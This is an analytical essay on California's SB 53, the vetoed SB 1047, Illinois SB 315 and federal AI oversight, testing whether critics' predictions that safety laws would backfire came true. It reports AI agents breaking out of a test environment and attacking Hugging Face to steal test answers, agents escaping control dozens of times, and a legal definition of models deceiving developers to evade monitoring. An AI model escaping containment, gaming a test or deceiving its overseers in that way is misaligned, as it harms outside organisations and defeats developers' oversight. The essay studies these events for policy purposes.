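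The evidence that AI developers cluster just below legal thresholds is thin. One possible case is Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, which reportedly used just under 10^26 operations. A federal executive order had required developers to report on models above that number until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so Anthropic may have had a small reason to stay below the threshold. But the model reportedly cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and at the projected 2024 price of compute, a $40 million run would have used about a quarter of the threshold. If Claude 3.7 was that far below, it is weak evidence of avoidance. Also in February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated at several times the threshold.

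A proper test would be to count the models just below and just above the threshold, as economists do with French firms. This is hard because the leading companies rarely publish how much computing they used. If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, they can't be used to distinguish a model at 90 percent of the threshold from one at 110 percent.

### Did safety frameworks become vaguer?

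SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). The law sets no particular standard for what developers must promise in their frameworks, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, but it requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

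A company that promises to run four named tests and delay release if a model fails one of them can clearly break that promise. Before the law, it risked only embarrassment by doing so, but now it also risks a fine. A company that promises to "evaluate risks as appropriate" faces little risk of a fine, because such a vague promise is hard to break.

The fine is a weak incentive, because the maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company large enough to face it. Lawyers may worry more about how a broken promise would look in a later lawsuit. Companies can also change their promises if they update the published framework within 30 days of a material change, as National Law Review explains. SB 1047 would have discouraged vagueness more strongly, because a weak protocol would have counted against a developer that had to prove it took reasonable care. *Trust but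 Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail frameworks should have as one of the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

The best evidence of what happened in practice comes from a dispute over an OpenAI model. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

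Ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework helped its defense, which fits the mechanism critics describe. But OpenAI published that version in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the law's penalty clause can't explain the wording. What companies wrote after it became law is a better test of the critics' claim.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. It is more specific than we would expect if the critics' mechanism were at work. OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, with different precautions for each tier. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that one of these dangers is loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

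The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four dangers for developers to assess, so European rules may have shaped the document as much as SB 53 did. Either way, a legal requirement seems to have led OpenAI to make a commitment it had not made voluntarily. Anthropic also published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document.

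Separating the voluntary policy from the legal document could weaken the law without making either document vaguer. A company can keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine, and put only what it is sure to do in the legal document. At OpenAI, though, the additional category was in the legal document. According to Forlini, the company had not published the tiers it promised there for any major model released between May and mid-September.

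The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warned in 2026 that many developers were quietly retreating from safety commitments, KQED reported. The retreat is consistent with the claim that penalties discourage firm promises, but equally consistent with companies finding their old promises too hard to keep while racing competitors.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

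Anthropic made the most prominent retreat in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version dropped that unilateral commitment, and Anthropic said it would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

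The timing fits the claim that penalizing companies for broken promises leads them to make fewer promises, and few promises would burden a company more than one to stop work. Anthropic gave different reasons. It said pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors continued. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that no single company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.

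These reasons are convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but they are also plausible, and the law is a weak alternative explanation. A pause could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales, so an extra $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision. The promise was also in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not in the compliance framework it had published in December.

SB 53 might still have mattered indirectly. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that no longer intended to pause would have had a legal reason to stop saying that it would. In that case, the law would have led Anthropic to withdraw a promise it was not going to keep, and the public would have learned that the company did not intend to pause. The law would have made Anthropic less careful only if the company would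 otherwise have left the promise in place and acted on it.

The new policy also added duties, including regular public reports on risk. It is unclear whether those reports will prevent more harm than the old promise would have, since Anthropic never had to show that it would keep the promise when doing so required a great sacrifice.

### Would developers have avoided damaging tests?

If a company tests a model and finds a dangerous ability, it creates a record that a prosecutor can later use. This gives companies a reason not to test, so that they can say they didn't know. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a badly designed disclosure law strengthens this incentive. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets how thorough they must be, it benefits from making them less rigorous or skipping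 them.

SB 53's duty to report on internal use could make developers less careful because, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, it requires only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. The incentive to skip assessments is limited because the company's framework must cover internal use, and failing to follow the framework is a violation.

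Whether a company saves money by skipping a safety test depends on the fines and liability it faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability that would cost $40 million to fix. The expected cost of testing is $4 million. If the only penalty for not testing is a $1 million fine, the company saves $3 million by skipping the test. Now suppose the company is also liable for harm, and a dangerous model released without a fix has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the company $1 billion. The expected liability from skipping the test is 10 percent of 5 percent of $1 billion, or $5 million, so testing is cheaper even without the fine.

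SB 1047 was closer to the second case, because it combined required tests with liability. The attorney general could also have asked for the unredacted report from each yearly audit, as LegiPlex explains. Developers could still have chosen easy tests, but skipping tests altogether would have been hard to defend as reasonable care.

The most direct evidence against test avoidance is that OpenAI kept publishing alarming results while SB 53 was in force. In August 2026, it said that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and it paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, which meant that Astra could find unknown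 flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Other evidence points the other way. OpenAI did not publish a loss-of-control tier for Astra, although its models had recently escaped a test. A bad result would have been especially awkward after that. The company may have skipped the assessment, or done it without publishing the result. OpenAI also limited what outside investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior over 18 days but agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Fear of lawsuits could explain these limits, but so could simple embarrassment.

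SB 53 alone isn't to blame for either result, because ordinary law already lets the state use a company's findings against it. OpenAI admitted to the California attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state cited the admission when it sued the company in November. Other developers may decide to keep fewer records of such events. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for assessments and letting companies report some problems anonymously or in aggregate, so that companies that look for problems aren't worse off than those that ignore them.

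### Would developers have copied one another?

Neil Chilson objected that companies would imitate one another's practices because a court could compare them when judging reasonable care. Imitation can raise standards at careless companies as well as lower them at careful ones. Suppose three developers have an 8, 4 and 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over a decade. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 12.6 percent. If all three copy the middle one, it falls to 11.5 percent. If they adopt practices that give each a 5 percent risk, it rises to 14.3 percent.

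Copying would therefore increase the danger only if the common practice was worse than the average of what companies would have done on their own, or if it stopped them from finding better methods. SB 1047 also let courts consider other factors, including the quality of the protocol itself, so a company with a better method could have defended it. SB 53 has no reasonable care standard, so its results can't show whether Chilson's prediction was right.

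### What has SB 53 revealed and punished?

SB 53's reporting rules didn't apply to their first major test, the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. A state official told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

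SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of those conditions, but that it was far from clear it met all of them. They also noted that incident reports need to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

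The public learned about the attack anyway. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI explained its own role five days later. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and it didn't require showing deception. But the behavior also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

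Compliance with the rest of SB 53 is hard to judge from outside. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026, and based the accusation partly on the missing risk tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

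On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, failing to follow its own internal policies, and withholding information from investigators. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53.

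If the allegations are true, OpenAI was careless while a safety law was in force, but nothing in them suggests that the law was the reason. The complaint blames a culture that put growth and rapid development first. The allegations support the claim that SB 53's reporting rules were ineffective better than the claim that the rules backfired. California's first official figures on safety incidents are due in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025), but they will be anonymous totals. A low number could mean that there were few serious incidents, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies did not report them.

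## Did either side change its argument when the bills changed?

Hirschman suspected that people predict backfires out of habit, whatever the measure. The AI bills since 2024 allow a rough test of this, because the same companies and trade groups commented on bills of very different strength. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for careless releases, while SB 53 mainly makes the largest ones publish documents. A critic who had read both should expect less harm from SB 53, so objecting to both equally strongly suggests habit rather than attention to the text.

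The test can mislead in two ways. Someone who thinks only Congress should regulate frontier models can consistently oppose both a mild state law and a severe one. AI also became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, so people could have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the bills.

### Who moved after the August 2024 amendments?

Anthropic moved furthest. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee chair that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency could easily be wrong about what works, and that rigid rules risked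 "locking the industry in" to poor practices. Anthropic tied this possible way for the law to backfire to particular clauses.

Anthropic proposed that developers of models costing more than $100 million publish a safety plan of their own design. The state would punish companies that had no plan or lied about following one. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

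The August amendments adopted some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, but legislators kept three provisions it had also wanted changed: the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the duties on computing clusters and the protection for contractors. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It still worried about injunctions before any harm had occurred and about how the state would regulate auditors, but expected the burdens to be manageable if officials were careful.

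Anthropic's objections shrank roughly in line with the changes to the bill, as you would expect if it was responding to the text. It also had less to lose than some competitors, because it already had the kind of safety policy the bill required.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day and did not mention the amendments. Its main argument, that national security and competitiveness call for federal rules, applied to almost any state bill on frontier models. But it also predicted that engineers would leave California, which would depend on how burdensome the bill was. OpenAI did not say whether the amended version would drive away fewer of them.

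NetChoice and its co-signers acknowledged the amendments but said they did not fix the "fundamental problem", which was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Lofgren and Eshoo also stayed opposed, but they said they would support the whistleblower protections and praised the new public reporting requirements. They also pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal laws that would override them, so their preference for federal rules on AI was not automatic.

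Some of the companies that SB 1047 would have covered toned down their criticism after the amendments, according to The Verge. Google still thanked Newsom for the veto.

### What did the critics say about a weaker law?

SB 53 is a better test than the amendments because it is much lighter than any version of SB 1047. Meta's public position softened. In August 2024 it said that SB 1047 threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" (Nolan 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). But companies have a reason to be polite about a law once it is signed, so what they said before the signing is better evidence.

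Before the bill passed, OpenAI was still warning of a kind of backfire. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, warning against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane, 2025). CEQA is a 1970 law that requires reviews of a project's environmental effects, and critics blame it for making housing much harder to build in California. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) explained that the comparison was appealing because CEQA seemed like a simple requirement but led to long and expensive court battles.

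CEQA does show that a law about paperwork can become a heavy burden. But many of CEQA's costs come from lawsuits by private opponents of a project, while the state attorney general enforces SB 53's penalties. Lehane also wrote that the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI was about to sign, already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. If so, OpenAI would have had little extra work to do in California.

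The similarity between the rules better supported Lehane's actual request, which was that California treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) combined a jeopardy claim with a futility claim, writing that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety".

SB 53 gave OpenAI some of what it wanted. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that companies can follow instead, if those rules are at least as strict. After the signing, OpenAI praised the law for creating a path to "harmonization with the federal government". Its reaction seems to have depended at least partly on the law's content.

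Andreessen Horowitz's objection changed less. In August 2024 the firm attacked SB 1047's perjury penalty, audits, shutdown requirement and treatment of fine-tuned models, none of which is in SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, granted that SB 53 had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups, but still said that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). That is hard to reconcile with a law that puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Two of the firm's own authors had asked for revenue thresholds four months earlier, though much higher ones.

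McCune also made a better argument, telling Reuters that the "biggest danger" was the precedent, because startups could not cope with 50 different sets of state rules, as Industry Insider — California reported. This prediction about other states looks mostly wrong so far. New York and Illinois followed California but copied much of its law, and the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as essentially a national framework.

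The related worry that one law would lead to stricter ones has more support. Albergotti reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 for this reason. Illinois added compulsory audits within a year, and in November 2026 California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns. But California's proposals came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack may have influenced legislators more than the precedent of SB 53 did.

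Accounts differ on how hard the companies fought SB 53. Project Liberty says most industry executives stayed neutral after Wiener asked Google, Meta, OpenAI and others for their views. Nolan says several AI companies lobbied against the bill.

### Were the trade groups more predictable?

Trade groups showed the clearest signs of opposing the bills out of habit. Chamber of Progress (2024) said in March 2024 that the original SB 1047 would "limit competition and slow innovation". In August it signed the letter calling for a veto of the amended bill and objecting to holding developers to a standard of reasonable care. A year later an analyst writing for the group complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti reported. Yet the group had also opposed the amended SB 1047, which reserved its penalties for actual harm or imminent danger.

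CalChamber's argument became narrower. In 2024, it claimed that SB 1047 could leave California more vulnerable to dangerous models built elsewhere. In September 2025, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) thanked legislators for improving SB 53 but said they would oppose it unless legislators made further changes. Their remaining argument that the law could backfire concerned the summaries of internal risks that developers must send to the state. If hackers or foreign governments stole these summaries, the groups wrote, the law could "unintentionally make us less safe".

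That is a real risk, but a small one. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff who need them, and a thief who got past those protections would have a summary, not the model.

In the same letter, the three groups complained that SB 53 exempted small developers, who might also build dangerous models. At the time, Andreessen Horowitz was warning that the law would squeeze out startups. Legislators could not have satisfied both objections, since extending the law to more small companies would have added to the burden on startups.

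The Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Newsom in August that SB 53's audit requirement would "drive innovation out of California". It also said that the version of New York's RAISE Act then heading to the governor would threaten open-source models. California's legislature dropped the audits the next month. The association was still listed as an opponent of SB 53 on September 11, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

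The table compares four organizations that took a public position on all three bills.

| Organization | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits probably exceed costs | Supported | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Critical before passage, favorable afterwards | Supported |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Consumer Technology Association | Supported the veto | Opposed, mainly over audits | Asked legislators to wait, citing audits |

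SB 315 reintroduced the audits, and this time the trade groups focused on them. CCIA (2026) asked for a veto, saying no credible system for such audits existed. The Consumer Technology Association said there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, and suggested waiting for results from other states.

Bos (2026) made the same point at greater length in NetChoice's testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, arguing that companies would have to "hire non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". She did not repeat NetChoice's 2024 claim that the harms were entirely theoretical.

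The audit objection responds to what was new in the bill, and people outside the industry share part of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that certified assessors and agreed methods for measuring the most serious risks don't yet exist. But the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, and they are easier to do than judging whether a model is safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which helped to shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that the auditor checks only whether a company is following its own framework (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). An auditor can find out whether a company ran the four tests it promised without determining how well those tests measure danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the groups' argument weak.

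The rest of Bos's testimony was less specific to the bill. She predicted that startups would suffer most, although the audits apply only to large developers. She also predicted that frontier development would leave Illinois, although the state had little of it. Finally, she argued that every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on AI capabilities and safety research. That assumes the money would come out of research, but a company with $500 million in revenue could also take it from marketing or profits.

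### Why did OpenAI support the stricter Illinois law?

OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315 before it passed, even though that bill is stronger than SB 53 because it adds audits, so the strength of a bill was not all that mattered to OpenAI. Lehane told WIRED, in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, that clear expectations matter "as AI systems become more capable", which suggests that OpenAI's position changed more because of the technology than because of the bill's wording.

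OpenAI may also have supported a moderate state law partly to prevent stricter ones. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a route to a national standard, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism". If states pass nearly identical laws, Congress can adopt the common version and then stop states from adding to it.

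OpenAI's views on liability were less settled than its support for SB 315 suggests. Earlier in 2026, it had backed a different Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

Public statements by individual companies can also understate the opposition, because a company can stay silent, or even welcome a law, while a group it helps to fund asks the governor for a veto. WIRED reports that Chamber of Progress, which fought SB 315, lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. The bills that passed were also the ones companies found easiest to accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

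### Did federal rules turn out to be lighter?

Many of SB 1047's opponents said they wanted federal rules instead. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Successful challenges would remove state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place. The order couldn't repeal state laws itself, and New York and Illinois completed their AI laws in 2026.

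In June 2026, an executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks from frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI wanted the job to go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

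Federal oversight was stricter in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing.

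SB 53 doesn't let California take a model off the market, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's two models were earning $10 million a day between them (an invented figure), nineteen days without them would have cost the company $190 million. Even SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge before stopping a release.

By July, Lehane was complaining about both the patchwork of state laws and "an undefined federal process", since the government was testing models before it had finished the rules for the tests. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

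These events undercut any assumption that moving the decision to Washington would reduce interference. Companies that expected a federal law to spare them the uncertainty of SB 1047 got more uncertainty from federal officials than from California. The events don't refute the case for federal rules, though, because OpenAI and others had asked for a clear national law and Congress had not passed one.

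The companies' own federal proposals were also demanding. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, asked for mandatory evaluation before release. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* also lists audits, incident reports, security for model weights, whistleblower protection and liability with no blanket exemptions among its terms. Each of these has a counterpart in SB 1047. OpenAI's proposal left out any power to block a release, and in exchange Congress would override state laws on frontier safety.

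OpenAI's proposal makes its 2024 objection look more sincere, since it said then that it agreed with the bill's aim but objected to a state pursuing it. But the proposal's details could still leave years when neither state nor federal rules are working. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state laws at once, while the federal tests and assessors would take years to build.

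Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic went further and proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This was a large change from July 2024, when Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurred. But it had written in its August 2024 letter that more prescriptive rules, as in the aerospace industry, might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right about testing methods, those practices are still unsettled, so growing danger is a likelier reason for the change than a mature science of safety.

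### Did supporters change their case?

Hirschman thought that reformers had habits of argument too, including the warning that failing to act will bring disaster. SB 1047's supporters often gave this warning. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described severe risks from "the next generation of AI" and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Former OpenAI employees warned of unprecedented cyberattacks and biological weapons in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024).

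Anthropic's version was the easiest to check because it gave a timeframe. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic said that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, citing its work with experts on biological and computer security. For hacking, the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's "critical" rating have largely borne out that forecast. They support it only as a warning about what models would be able to do, because the attack caused far less damage than SB 1047's definition of critical harm required. In a letter that same month, NetChoice cited research concluding that language models could not acquire new skills independently, a conclusion that has held up much less well.

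By 2026 supporters could point to events as well as forecasts. Dougherty reported that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, said AI had already inspired a mass shooting and helped in an attack on a water utility. The utility attack is close to what the Illinois law addresses, but the shooting is further away. The law is about such things as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and a company could follow its published framework without preventing a user from becoming violent.

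Supporters' warnings about the danger changed much less than the remedy in the bills. They cited the risk of catastrophe in 2024 to argue for making developers liable, and again in 2025 to argue for making them publish documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and that a liability law would cut this to 1.5 percent and a disclosure law to 1.9 percent. Both laws would help, so it is reasonable to support the weaker one after losing the stronger one. But anyone who thought the stronger law was the bare minimum should say that the weaker one is not enough.

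Some people changed their arguments when the bills changed. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X that SB 53 was a step forward but still needed stronger outside evaluations, according to Nolan. Wisor said much the same about the Illinois legislation, arguing that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model.

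Anthropic's argument also changed in a way that is hard to explain by the text of the bills. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to companies, and warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 does add a fine for breaking a published promise, but it has nothing like the liability that Anthropic had wanted as a stronger incentive.

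Other supporters used a version of Hirschman's mutual reinforcement argument. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) said the law would both boost innovation and protect the public. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, called it a win for "the AI industry as a whole". California's investment boom since then is consistent with the law doing little harm to innovation, but it isn't evidence that the law helped.

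There is a better argument that laws and voluntary commitments reinforce each other. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that writing companies' voluntary commitments into law would create a level playing field, and Anthropic told legislators that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. A common minimum can prevent such cuts, as the racing model showed. But SB 53 sets a low minimum because it lets each company write its own framework, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even with the law in force.

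Supporters had a stronger case when they answered a specific objection by pointing to a clause in the law. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, told Nolan that fears for startups were "overblown" because most of SB 53's duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which is correct. He also said that the law covered only models costing hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. That figure was probably too high even then, given the reported cost of Claude 3.7.

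Encode AI (2025) published a coalition letter to Newsom that relied on an analogy to social media. It said that policymakers had failed to foresee its harms 15 years earlier, and that the same companies were now leading the race to build AI. The comparison is a reason to pay attention early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a disclosure law and a liability law. The letter's signers could have sent almost the same letter in support of SB 1047.
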